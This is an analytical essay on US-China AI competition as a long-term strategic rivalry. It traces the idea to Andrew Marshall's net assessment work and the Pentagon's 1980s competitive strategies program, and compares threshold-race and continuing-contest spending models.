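# AI rivalry as a long-term strategic competition: the marathon view and its Cold War origins

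## Sprint or marathon: two pictures of the AI rivalry

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials and analysts in both countries expect the technology to affect the military and economic balance between them. The two countries compete to build frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. They also compete for users abroad and for compute, the computing power that companies need to train and run those models, which depends on advanced chips and electricity. In May 2026 the advisory firm American Global Strategies (2026) judged that the United States still led in AI overall, but that China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were challenging American models on cost and accessibility, if not yet on capability.

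American debate about how to conduct this rivalry draws on two pictures of it. The first is a sprint, or more exactly a threshold race, in which the first side to reach some capability wins most or all of what is at stake. The threshold is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The argument is that a country with AGI could use it to advance science, weapons, industry and the design of better AI. Each gain would make the next one come sooner, so a small head start would widen before the rival could close it. Eventually the leader would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If every step of this argument holds, a few months' lead at the right moment would matter more than almost anything a country could do afterwards.

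The second picture is a long-term competition, a rivalry with no expected end date in which both sides have limited resources. New capabilities still matter, but none of them ends the contest. The follower matches each one after a lag, and by then the leader has usually moved on. A six-month lead lets the leader use each new capability six months earlier, which is valuable, but the leader has to keep advancing to stay ahead. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy or a military, matters as much as invention, because a model that most factories and headquarters don't use adds little to national power. So does endurance, a country's ability to keep up an effort for years, given its money, energy, people and public consent. Applied to AI, this is the marathon view, which holds that sustained performance over years will decide the rivalry, regardless of who reaches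 any one capability first.

### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

Joseph Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorted the people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was writing in August 2025 about how much the federal government should spend on AI. It was spending $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. American private investment in AI had reached $109 billion in 2024, and aggressive estimates put capital spending at $2.35 trillion by 2030. Whether the government should spend far more or hold back depends on what one expects AI to do.

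Sprinters believe that AGI is close and that the first country to get it will secure lasting, probably permanent, geopolitical advantages. Webster places Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk in this camp, along with some national security specialists such as Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. The company leaders have an obvious interest in this belief, because it makes their product the most important thing a government could buy. Webster concedes this but thinks the sprinters may still be right, because recent advances have repeatedly come faster than experts forecast and some sprinters may know of developments that are not public.

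Marathoners expect AI to improve and spread sector by sector, with finance, insurance, health and transportation perhaps among the first to change. They doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030, and some doubt that it ever will. They think inference (running finished models for users) will matter more than training (building ever stronger models). Webster considers them the dominant camp among experts in both countries, including many Chinese technologists and many American specialists on China, such as Kyle Chan, Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider.

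Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the current boom to the dot-com bubble. Webster counts the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among them. They point to slow real-world deployment and warn that treating AI as a moonshot sends capital to the wrong places.

Few Chinese figures are sprinters on their public record, though Webster makes an exception for the AI company DeepSeek. He also notes that China was building fewer AI data centers than the United States and that many of China's reportedly stood unused, which would be odd for a government that thought it was racing to AGI. But the public record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Webster says the Communist Party sees AGI as a possible source of political instability and rival centers of power, which gives Chinese technologists who privately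 expect AGI a reason to keep quiet. He also cites the China specialist Julian Gewirtz on the possibility that Beijing is pursuing AGI covertly.

Webster sides with the marathoners "for now", mainly because their approach is the easiest to scale up or down as evidence comes in. Each of the three camps has its own list of policies, and each combines a view of when AGI will arrive with a view of what getting there first would be worth. A person can hold one view without the other. An analyst might expect AGI within two years but also expect the rival to match it a few months later, with no permanent advantage to anyone. That analyst agrees with the sprinters about timing but rejects their conclusion, and so fits none of the camps. Another might expect AGI in the 2040s and still believe that its first owner will dominate the world. Today that person would probably recommend what a marathoner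 recommends, despite believing in a threshold race.

### Three claims in one word

The word "marathon" is similarly ambiguous, because people use it to make at least three different claims. The first is that AI will spread slowly through economies and armed forces. The second is that the contest has no finish line, meaning no capability that wins it for the first country to acquire it. The third is advice that a country must keep up its effort for many years. The metaphor does not help to distinguish these claims, and it conflicts with the second, because a real marathon has a finish line and the first runner across it wins.

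None of the three follows from the others. AI could take twenty years to spread through hospitals, banks and ministries while a handful of laboratories closed in on a system that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so the rivalry could have a finish line even if AI spread slowly. AI could also spread quickly without either side reaching such a point. If American and Chinese firms each adopted every new model within weeks, and the trailing country stayed only a short time behind, the rivalry would continue at a higher level of technology.

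The need for sustained effort is a separate question from whether a rivalry has an end or how slowly the technology spreads. The race to the Moon had a clear finish line, yet the United States had to fund it for eight years, from President Kennedy's commitment in 1961 to the landing in 1969. A rivalry without an end does not necessarily require constant effort. Where copying is cheap, a government may do better to let its rival pay for the discoveries and to spend only in bursts itself. Slow spread also does not imply that a country should keep spending heavily. Webster's skeptics start from slow deployment, much as his marathoners do, but conclude that Washington should commit scarce resources only where the benefits are beyond dispute.

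American Global Strategies shows how much the meaning of "marathon" can vary, because it uses the word for a contest it considers fast and urgent. In a May 2026 paper, the firm wrote that "the AI race is a marathon, not a sprint", meaning that the United States needs a sustained national commitment over the coming decade to innovation and to the adoption of American AI around the world. The firm calls AI one of history's fastest-moving markets and expects the competition to depend largely on which power can innovate and drive global adoption fastest. It also calls for urgent action, giving the United States a window of "years, not decades" to lay the foundations of a democratic AI order, which is closer to a deadline than to an open-ended contest.

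The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Figures on how many businesses use AI help test the claim that it spreads slowly, but not whether AGI would be decisive. How quickly followers have caught up with leaders is evidence about whether there is a finish line. Budgets, power supplies and opinion polls help show whether a country can sustain an effort, but not whether it needs to. In its strict form, the marathon view holds that there is no finish line and that performance must be sustained, which can be true whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. Webster's marathoners argue mostly from diffusion and timescales, so their position is close to the marathon view but not identical to it.

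### Andrew Marshall and the Office of Net Assessment

The idea of a great-power rivalry without a finish line is much older than the debate about AI. Its best-known American proponent was Andrew Marshall (1921–2019), who argued in a 1972 report that the United States should plan for a long-term competition with the Soviet Union. Marshall spent most of his career on a method for such planning called net assessment, which compares two rivals' strengths, weaknesses, habits and trends over many years to find problems and opportunities. The "net" refers to the comparison. An estimate of Soviet forces alone, however accurate, would not be a net assessment, because it leaves out how those forces would fare against American ones.

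The Pentagon gave Marshall an office for this work. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, traces the Office of Net Assessment to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense. They wanted independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union: where it stood, which way it was moving, and where each side had the advantage. Marshall directed the office until he was 93. He served under eight presidents, from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026).

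The office stayed small, with about a dozen staff and, according to Krepinevich, about $20 million a year for research. Outside contractors did much of that research. The office had influence because its director advised the secretary of defense and sent findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders, so the military services and other departments could not block or weaken them. The studies were mostly classified and often looked 20 to 30 years ahead.

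The quality of the office's assessments is hard to judge from outside. Krepinevich's main example of their success is China. In the 1990s most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the existing international order, while the office's analysts concluded that its leaders meant to build the means to overturn that order. If his account is right, the forecast was impressive. But Krepinevich once worked in the office, and one successful forecast is little evidence of its overall record when the others are largely secret. The office also had critics in Congress. On 7 February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to the new secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether it was still necessary. Grassley requested information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on a decade of its contracts, and said he was concerned about financial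 waste.

Five weeks later, on 13 March 2025, Hegseth abolished the office. The order was in a memo that Breaking Defense obtained and described in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. Civilian employees were to move to other jobs in the department, military personnel were to return to their services, and contracting officials were to end the office's contracts. The memo also gave the deputy secretary of defense 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen after a restructuring, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025).

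Whether the office exists today depends on what one counts as the office. The Historical Office's list, current to August 2026, places the director of net assessment among former and disestablished positions. The entry ends with Marshall's successor, James Baker, whose tenure ended on the day of Hegseth's order, and it mentions no revival. Yet The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, and its budget is reportedly smaller. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a page of federal budget data, lists a Pentagon request for about $3.5 million for one of the office's research lines at the end of June 2025, more than three months after the abolition. The request may reflect a plan to rebuild the office, or only a budget that officials had drafted earlier.

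The two accounts can be reconciled. The Historical Office lists senior officials and the posts they held, and it says the list is not comprehensive. A small unit lower in the hierarchy, without a director who personally advises the secretary, could exist without appearing there. Most likely, as of late 2026, a reduced office carries on some work under the old name, while the independent post that Marshall held for four decades remains abolished.

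## How net assessment analyses a long rivalry

Marshall worked out the reasoning behind net assessment at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California that did much of its work for the US Air Force. His report *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, numbered R-862, came out in April 1972, and the government kept it classified until 2010. Its summary, translated into German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), contains little about particular weapons because Marshall was proposing a different way for the Air Force to decide which weapons it needed.

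### The argument of R-862

Marshall's premise was that the United States and the Soviet Union were in an extended competition in strategic arms, mainly long-range nuclear forces. He expected it to continue whatever the two governments agreed in the arms-control talks then under way, which produced a first treaty a month later. He thought the competition was practically unavoidable, but that Washington could influence its character somewhat through treaties and rather more through the way it competed. American planners therefore had to study the main features of the competition, partly to check the premise. They then had to decide what the United States wanted from the competition and find a strategy for getting it.

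Deciding what the United States wanted was difficult. Opponents of new weapons programs based their arguments almost entirely on stability, the aim of preventing the arms race from speeding up or leading to war. Marshall treated stability as one goal among several. The United States also wanted to deter nuclear attacks on itself and its allies, to be able to carry out limited strikes, to make accidental war less likely and to slow the spread of weapons-grade material. It wanted to keep its own position affordable and make the Soviet position harder to sustain.

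These goals conflict. A missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos might force Moscow into expensive rebuilding, but it might also tempt Soviet commanders to fire early in a crisis. Marshall did not rank the goals. He thought the government could agree on a list only through vigorous internal argument, and he conceded that without such a list it was hard to say what the strategy should be.

Over any short period, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a more or less fixed budget for strategic forces, so a new bomber meant fewer missiles or less research. American planners could therefore gain either by improving their own forces or by leading the Soviet Union to spend its money on something less dangerous. Whether a weapon was worth buying depended on how the two sides would compare after the Soviet Union had adjusted to it.

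Marshall wrote that the more serious classified studies showed the two sides adjusting to each other in slower and more complicated ways than many people in the arms-control debate believed. He considered it either demonstrably false or very doubtful that each American deployment quickly set off a matching Soviet one, and vice versa. On both sides, large organizations with conflicting goals made the decisions, and their internal procedures delayed and weakened every response.

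He had taken this view partly from research on companies. The organization scholars Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert had argued that a firm's departments bargain with each other, follow routines and usually settle for an option that is good enough, so the firm does not behave like one person with complete information. Marshall and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, looked for similar behavior in Soviet military spending. As Balzer (2024) recounts, they concluded that the German invasion had left the Soviet Union inclined to spend heavily on air defenses for its territory and on shorter-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union also had a separate air-defense service with great influence, which the United States lacked. Its Ground Forces, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, had less interest than the US Air Force in striking another continent.

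To predict how the Soviet Union would respond to a move, an analyst following Marshall would ask which military service had to respond, what that service usually bought, whose budget would fund the response and how many years a change would take. An analyst who pictured the Soviet Union as a single calculating mind would look instead for its best response. Marshall's approach can make a rival easier to predict, since a military service's habits often outlast the ministers in charge of it. But the analyst may also find that the rival might not respond at all, or might do something for internal reasons that only looks like a response.

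By the end of the 1970s, the study of long-term military competition had split into two schools, one applying business planning and the other a revised form of traditional economics. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, compared the Defense Department to a firm with competitors. A firm must decide how to make a product at the lowest cost, how much of it to make, and which products to make. Only the choice of products requires a regular look at the long-term competition, and Marshall thought American planners were neglecting that choice.

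### Where to lead, and what it costs

In 1972 the question of which products to make was most pressing in research and development. The United States had been able to lead in every technology it considered important, but the Soviet Union was closing the gap, and Marshall thought America had to insist on leading in fewer fields. He wanted planners to compare the cost of leading in a field with the cost of following, and to identify where the United States could save money by letting the Soviets go first, where it had to stay ahead, and where new research could create an advantage.

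The side that follows knows that the technology works and can skip some of the leader's dead ends. But following is dangerous in fields where a surprise would do serious harm before the follower could catch up, so the choice between leading and following has to differ from field to field.

Marshall also thought the United States could, within limits, make the Soviets spend more in some areas. As he saw it, this could both raise total Soviet spending and divert money from forces that might threaten the United States more. He wanted to steer the competition toward activities in which America was strong and the Soviet Union was weak, which first required identifying those activities.

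He warned most sharply that if costs kept rising, the United States could price itself out of the competition or at least handicap itself badly. The Soviet Union had already overtaken it in the size of its strategic forces and, as far as anyone could compare the figures, in spending on them. Yet American planners still spent heavily on protection against unlikely developments, as they had when they were far ahead. This left too little money for likelier dangers and for measures that would add to Soviet difficulties.

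Some invented figures show how this could happen without any defeat or technical failure. Suppose both sides have flat budgets, and the price of an American missile rises 7 percent a year while the price of a Soviet one rises 2 percent. After ten years, the American budget buys about half as many missiles as it did at the start, while the Soviet budget still buys more than four-fifths as many. Rising quality could justify some of the American price increase, but only if it gave the United States something it needed against Soviet forces.

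Part of Marshall's remedy was to use Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to uncertain events and revise them as evidence comes in. For example, two protective measures might each cost $5 billion. One prevents a $50 billion loss that has a 1 percent chance of happening, so its expected benefit is $0.5 billion. The other prevents a $20 billion loss that has a 50 percent chance, so its expected benefit is $10 billion. A planner who looks only at the worst case would buy the first, even though the second has 20 times the expected benefit. This arithmetic is less helpful with nuclear war, because no sum of money represents the loss and nobody knows the probability well, but it still helps planners notice when a budget treats every conceivable threat as certain.

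Marshall argued against unilateral restraint. In his view, a good competitor does not give up weapons that can destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos and command bunkers, in the hope that an opponent still building them will follow. The side whose silos are at risk must pay for countermeasures or scrap an expensive system, while the other side may avoid such costs. This reasoning is sound on money but less convincing for the whole list of goals, because if both sides can destroy each other's silos, each has more reason to strike first.

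The report ended by proposing a research program. Marshall wanted intelligence work on how Soviet organizations made decisions, histories of the competition since the Second World War, and games in which two teams would build up their forces over many simulated years. He also wanted regular net assessments, which became the work of his Pentagon office.

### The Competitive Strategies Initiative

In February 1986 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, announced that he would make "competitive strategies" a major theme of his department. A competitive strategy is a plan that uses a country's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses and takes the rival's responses into account. Weinberger acted largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had known Marshall at RAND. Marshall readily acknowledged that the idea was not new. Earlier officials had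 tried to influence Soviet spending, but mostly on a hunch, with little staff work and at best a rough estimate of what each side would pay. Weinberger wanted the whole Pentagon to do this systematically.

The fullest account of what happened is Andre's *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (1990), a review that the Pentagon's own Competitive Strategies Office commissioned from a defense contractor. Andre sympathized with the program and blamed much of its trouble on its opponents in the military, so his account of their motives calls for some caution. He also harshly criticized the quality of the program's work, and given his sympathies, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

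The program assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a long-term competition, and that military power was only one part of it, though an important one in peace, crisis and war. It also assumed that both sides had limited defense resources, and that the Soviets already thought in terms of competitive strategies and others could learn to do the same.

Planners were to think through at least three moves before recommending the first: an American action, the Soviet response, and the American answer to that response. Andre illustrates the reason with the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each long-range missile. Judged as a single move, this looked excellent because it multiplied American striking power at modest cost. But the Soviet Union had larger missiles, which could carry more warheads once it mastered the technique, and those warheads then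 threatened America's own silos. A planner who had taken the Soviet response seriously might still have gone ahead, but would have had to plan for vulnerable silos.

The planning period began five years out, when the existing defense program ended, and extended fifteen to twenty years or more into the future. Ordinary Pentagon planning looked about six years ahead and mostly repaired American weaknesses or reacted to changes in funding. The new planners were instead supposed to look for only the most promising opportunities. A new capability could be a weapon or a better way of training, organizing or fighting with equipment the armed forces already had.

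The Pentagon called the effect it sought "leverage", and its guidance listed several ways to get it. An American move could push the Soviets to divert money to less threatening forces, or make what they already owned obsolete. It could establish an area of lasting American skill, confront the Soviets with a capability they had not expected, or make them doubt that their own plans would work. It could also encourage them to keep forces that were easy to defeat. This sometimes requires keeping quiet about a rival's weaknesses, because a rival that learns how weak a favorite weapon is may stop buying it.

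Predictability also mattered. The guidance described a reasonably rational opponent as preferable, and advised planners to provoke responses that fitted the opponent's established values and interests. This is in slight tension with Marshall's picture of slow, divided organizations. The two are compatible if "rational" means only that the opponent pursues its habitual aims in recognizable ways, but not if planners expect it to find the best response every time.

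Another rule was that "all advantages are only temporary". How long an advantage lasted depended on what it was and how able and willing the opponent was to react. Planners could therefore use time strategically by distracting the opponent, releasing information when it was least able to respond, or launching several actions so close together that it could not deal with one before the next arrived. They also needed to estimate the opponent's reaction time, because a modest advantage that takes a rival ten years to match can be worth more than a large one that it copies in a year.

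Policymakers had four options in each area. They could invest to keep a lead, hold their own where neither side was ahead, look for a way to compete from weakness where the opponent had the advantage, or decline to compete. These options turned Marshall's questions about leading and following into choices that policymakers could budget for. Declining to compete is the most difficult for a large bureaucracy, because some service or office is usually responsible for the area that leaders propose to abandon. When Weinberger's staff asked for examples of programs that supported the initiative, a senior official in one of the services replied that the service's current budget plan was a competitive strategy.

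### What the task forces and war games did

The first task force had fifteen members and ninety days, from July to October 1987, to study a conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The members began with more than 100 possible Soviet vulnerabilities and reduced them to 38 points of potential leverage, 19 of which were of direct military interest to the Pentagon. From these they developed four proposals. NATO would attack Soviet air bases, with unmanned aircraft going in first. It would use long-range mobile weapons to hit advancing forces before Soviet artillery could reach NATO's own forces. It would disrupt Soviet command by blocking the options that Soviet officers had planned in advance. It would prepare large offensives in several regions at once, because Soviet leaders feared a long war on many fronts.

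Every member of the council of senior officials overseeing the program judged the first three proposals feasible. They split predictably over the fourth, which the secretary of the Navy ranked highest and the secretaries of the Army and the Air Force considered infeasible. A committee of intelligence chiefs examined the nine Soviet vulnerabilities on which this proposal depended and found one valid, five conditional and three invalid. The procedure worked as intended, because it showed that an attractive plan relied mostly on weaknesses that were conditional or did not exist.

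In March 1988 a war-game committee began testing the proposals with two computer models of combat and two political-military exercises in which a "red team" of Soviet specialists played the opponent. After six months it concluded that the proposals would strengthen deterrence, but its evidence was weaker than that conclusion suggests. The committee did not have time to run its combat simulations repeatedly. It also had not been asked to test whether the proposals would still help if the Pentagon paid for them by cutting existing forces, so its work left out the resource limit with which Marshall had begun.

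Another flaw in the simulations was that the committee compared existing forces using existing plans with forces that had both new weapons and new ways of fighting. The Joint Staff, which serves the nation's top military officers, pointed out that any difference in the results could have come from either change. Andre accepted the technical criticism but inferred that if new ways of fighting accounted for some of the gain, the Pentagon might get part of the benefit with the weapons it already had. A run with the new methods and the old weapons would have tested this. The Pentagon started a follow-on study to separate the effects and planned a second phase that would add Soviet countermeasures, but it stopped the work in 1989 before that phase began. In May 1990 the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, reported that the simulations had not clearly validated the strategies.

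A second task force, with nine members, spent the second half of 1988 studying non-nuclear weapons that could achieve strategic effects. It identified four points of leverage: the Soviet ability to sustain a war, the security of Soviet territory, the Soviet system for developing weapons, and information warfare. Most reviewers found the report too abstract to act on, since it listed what the Pentagon should threaten without explaining how.

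By then the initiative was in trouble, mainly because of money. Weinberger had said from the start that the chosen strategies would influence the defense budget. The first task force's list of promising technologies favored unmanned vehicles, missiles, mines and sensors, and paid little attention to the manned aircraft and other major systems the services wanted most. When the war-game committee asked for data on highly secret weapons programs, officials delayed for months. On 30 November 1988, Deputy Secretary William Taft put that work on hold for the rest of the Reagan administration. According to Andre, people close to the initiative believed that the services and the Joint Staff had arranged the order. His sources were on the losing side of the dispute, but the order did protect the programs most likely to be hurt by a comparison.

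The change of administration in January 1989 completed the decline of the competitive strategies program, which the budget fight had begun. George Bush had praised competitive strategies in his election campaign, but his secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, at first showed little interest. The office that ran the program shrank to one officer and now sat five levels below the secretary. Meanwhile, communist rule was collapsing in Eastern Europe, so the opponent the program had planned for was changing fundamentally. Cheney's department set up a review group in July 1990 to consider a revised version of the program. While the program was active, it never led directly to a decision by the secretary of defense on the long-term competition.

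Andre nevertheless called the initiative "at least a qualified success", partly because of the reaction in Moscow. Soviet journals and newspapers published scores of articles about it, many of them alarmed, and he suggested that it may have had more effect in the Soviet Union than in the United States. The articles are weak evidence of that, since Soviet officials had propaganda reasons to denounce an American military program, and he had no figures showing that the Soviet Union changed what it bought.

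### An AI example in three moves

A hypothetical case shows how the procedure might apply to AI. Suppose American officials want governments in Africa and Southeast Asia to build their public services on American AI. They propose spending $2 billion a year to subsidize access to American frontier models, hosted in data centers that American companies operate. The plan uses the American lead in the most capable models and assumes that Chinese companies have little computing power to spare for foreign customers. Judged as a single move, it looks promising because ministries would get better AI at a low price and become used to American suppliers.

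To find the likely response, the officials look at what Chinese organizations already do. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, so their easiest response is to keep releasing them and add versions in local languages. This costs them little because they would have trained most of those models anyway. A ministry could run such a model on its own machines, and if it dislikes depending on a foreign data center, it might prefer that model even to a better American one. The Chinese government might instead pay for Chinese data centers abroad, which would be far more expensive and would use chips that Chinese companies need at home. It might also do nothing if no Chinese agency had both the responsibility for responding and the money to do it.

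The American response depends on which of these happens. If Beijing builds data centers, Washington may choose not to match them, since the effort draws Chinese chips and money away from uses that worry Washington more. The free models are a harder problem. Washington could raise the subsidy every year, but it would be spending more and more to compete with something that is almost free to the customer. It could instead support American open-weight models, or spend the money on things that a free model does not replace, such as trained staff, security testing, good data in local languages and long-term technical support.

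The officials would then revise their first move. Subsidized access would lose most of its value once a free model became good enough for tax offices and clinics, which might take a year or two. Training and support would last longer and would still be useful if the best model came from somewhere else. So they would put perhaps a quarter of the money into access and the rest into people and support. They would also record which response they expected, how soon, and what it would cost China. If Chinese companies did something else, the officials would know within a couple of years that they had misjudged their rival.

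The first of two difficulties in this example is that ministries in third countries decide the outcome by choosing what to use. According to Andre, the goals of third countries received the least attention of all the questions the Pentagon's planners were supposed to study in the 1980s. That was partly excusable because the planners had a two-sided military contest in mind, but it would be a serious mistake in a competition for foreign users.

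The other difficulty is how fast AI changes. The Pentagon's planning period began five years out, but a rival may match an AI model within months. A lead in models is therefore useful but too brief to be the kind of lasting strength the method requires. The institutions that keep producing good models might qualify, as might alliances or a reliable electricity supply. Long-range planning makes sense for those, but officials would have to reconsider particular moves several times a year.

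### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that planners cannot do what the method requires. The first task force spent most of its ninety days organizing itself and developing its own first move, which left little time for the Soviet response or the American answer. Andre judged that its real planning horizon was closer to five years than to fifteen. He proposed giving future groups about six months and outside experts to play the opponent. More time would help, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Five possible actions, five responses to each and five answers to each response make 125 sequences, even before considering how technology or third countries might change over fifteen years. Planners can examine only a few of these, so the result depends heavily on their judgment about which ones matter.

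Secrecy makes that judgment hard to check. R-862 remained classified for 38 years, and both task forces wrote secret reports. Defenders reasonably reply that publishing the weaknesses a strategy is meant to exploit would show the opponent what to fix. But secrecy also shielded officials from each other's scrutiny. The war-game committee assessed a strategy based on advanced technology without most of the secret programs that might have been central to it. Andre wanted planners to have enough information on such programs to judge them, and he thought other Pentagon studies would benefit from the kind of scrutiny the war games had received. Wider access inside the government, along with outside reviewers who hold security clearances, would largely address this problem without revealing anything to the opponent.

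Critics also worry about threat inflation, the tendency to make a rival look more dangerous than it is. An office whose work depends on a long competition has a reason to find one everywhere. R-862 gives this worry some support. Marshall wanted researchers to test whether the competition was unavoidable, but he also wanted the government to develop a case that it was and persuade a wider public. Promoting that case makes it harder to test the question honestly.

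In the 1980s, however, some members of the first task force overestimated American strengths and underestimated Soviet ones, so the record does not show a simple bias toward alarm. They knew, for example, that junior Soviet commanders showed little initiative, and at first assumed that Soviet planning for large campaigns was equally rigid, when it was sophisticated and flexible. Focusing on a rival's weaknesses makes this kind of error more likely. Defenders of the method can also argue that a proper comparison should reduce exaggeration, because it counts the rival's budget limits, internal quarrels and failures along with its weapons. That argument is convincing in principle, but in practice it depends on whether analysts are free to report that the rival is weaker than their superiors think, or that the competition is not worth continuing.

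The hardest objection to answer is that it is difficult to tell whether a long-range assessment was right. If the Soviet Union spent more on air defense after an American move, it might have done so anyway, and if it did nothing, a planner could say that the effect would come later. Andre compared competitive strategies to diamond mining, in which a miner may work for a very long time before finding a gem. This is a fair warning against impatience, but by the same reasoning almost any period without results could count as normal. Business planners can judge their progress by profit and growth, but military planners have no equivalent in peacetime. Andre acknowledged this gap and called for better measures of success, including ones that planners could apply at intermediate points.

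A plan made in 1986 with a twenty-year horizon assumed a Soviet opponent until 2006, but the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991. The Pentagon's planners had asked the intelligence agencies several times for a paper on alternative Soviet futures and never received one. Marshall's defenders can point out that he wanted the premise of a long competition checked, and that the method was meant to improve choices under uncertainty, not to predict dates. That defense is reasonable, but if the value of an assessment does not lie in its forecasts, then a forecast that comes true is not much evidence in its favor either. The fairest test is whether planners wrote down specific expectations about the rival's next response and changed course when those expectations proved wrong. The initiative of the 1980s ended too early to be judged by that test.

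Net assessment analyses a rivalry as a series of moves, responses and counter-responses. This assumes that the rival will still be able to respond and that the response will still matter, which net assessment's own procedures cannot test. Against the Soviet Union, the assumption was sensible for any single weapon or technology short of a successful first strike. In a threshold race over AI, later moves would come too late to matter, and a planner who had put less into the first move to prepare for them would have made a fatal error.

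## What changes when a race has no finish line: two models

How much a side should spend, and whether it can safely hold back, depends on whether reaching some capability would end the contest. Two small models show why. Each has two sides, which can stand for the United States and China. Amounts are in billions of dollars and are made up for illustration.

### A race to a threshold

In the threshold race, the first side to reach some capability wins a prize worth V, and the other side gets nothing. One side spends x billion dollars a year and its rival spends y. Each billion gives a side a chance a of reaching the threshold that year, so one side's yearly chance of winning is ax and its rival's is ay. (Strictly, these are rates, so they can exceed 1 when a side expects to win in less than a year.) Both sides keep spending until one wins, and they discount future money at a rate r.

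While the race lasts, a side expects to gain axV a year and pays x, for a net flow of x(aV − 1). The flow may stop because that side wins or because its rival does, and money that comes later is worth less. Dividing the flow by the sum of those three rates gives the value of taking part:

x(aV − 1) / (r + ax + ay)

If aV is greater than 1, a billion dollars buys more than a billion dollars' worth of expected prize, and the value always rises with x. There is therefore no best amount to spend, and only the budget sets a limit. Suppose a is 0.01, V is 500, r is 0.05 and the rival spends 10 a year. Spending 10 is then worth 160, 20 is worth 229, 40 is worth 291 and 100 is worth 348. Further spending keeps raising the value toward 400, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

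The rival reasons the same way, so both sides spend all they can. In this simple version, both benefit. If both raise their spending from 10 to 40, the value to each rises from 160 to 188, because the prize arrives sooner while the expected total cost stays at 100. The waste and danger of real races come from factors the formula omits, such as the lower returns on hurried spending and the accidents that haste can cause.

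Fear of losing can start a race even when the prize is not worth the money. Suppose V is only 50, so aV is 0.5, but the side that loses also suffers damage worth 200. Each side does best to spend nothing if its rival spends nothing, but to spend its whole budget once the rival spends more than about 1.7 a year, mainly to stop the rival from winning. Both sides can therefore settle into spending nothing or spending their whole budgets, depending on what each expects the other to do.

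This bears on a dispute over whether the AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing as such a dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper rejects that description, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. The description is nearly accurate when the prize is large, since aV above 1 makes racing the best choice whatever the other side does. But the paper has the better argument when fear of losing is the main motive, because a government that starts to race may create the rival it feared.

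### A contest that continues

The continuing contest has no prize that ends it. Each year, the two sides divide a value v in proportion to their stocks of capability, which could include models, chips, data centers, trained staff and working institutions. A side with twice its rival's stock gets two-thirds of the value. Each stock loses a fraction d a year as equipment wears out and knowledge goes out of date. Each billion dollars a side spends adds one unit to its stock.

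An extra unit of stock increases a side's share, but by less the more it already has. When each side holds a stock K, one more unit brings in v/(4K) a year. That income fades as the unit wears out and the side discounts what comes later, so in total it is worth v/(4K(r + d)). A side stops adding units when the next one is worth only what it costs, which happens when K equals v/(4(r + d)). Holding the stock at that level means replacing the fraction d that disappears each year, so each side spends

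vd / (4(r + d))

The result holds only if the sides are equal and neither expects its own spending to change what the other does. With v at 100 and r at 0.05, it gives the following figures for capability that goes out of date quickly and capability that goes out of date slowly.

| | d = 0.35 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock held by each side | 62.5 | 250 |
| Yearly spending by each side | 21.9 | 12.5 |
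| What each side keeps of its yearly 50 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| Time for half of a one-off addition to wear out | about 2 years | about 14 years |

When capability goes out of date quickly, each side spends 75 percent more a year than when it lasts, but holds only a quarter as much. Almost all the money replaces capability that has just become outdated, and both sides still end up with half. Heavy spending on AI is therefore no evidence that a finish line is near, because a rivalry without one would also produce it if models became obsolete fast enough. Frontier models resemble the first column, while power lines, engineering schools and well-run laboratories are closer to the second. Capability that lasts costs less to maintain but more to build, since each side has to accumulate 250 units before its yearly spending can fall to the lower level.

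In the continuing contest, neither side spends more than a quarter of the yearly value, however fast capability wears out. A side that went from 62.5 units to 100 while its rival did not change would get back only about 59 cents on the last dollar, but in the threshold race the last dollar always brings back more than it costs. Marshall's advice to choose carefully where to lead makes sense in the continuing contest because money beyond a certain point is better spent elsewhere.

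Grossmann, Lang and Dietl (2011) study a similar contest in *Transitional Dynamics in a Tullock Contest with a General Cost Function*. Two contestants build up stocks over an unlimited period, again taking each other's plans as given. They found that the stocks reach their long-run levels sooner when they depreciate faster and when the contestants are less patient. In AI, that would mean that after a few years, an early lead in models matters less than the ability to keep paying for new ones.

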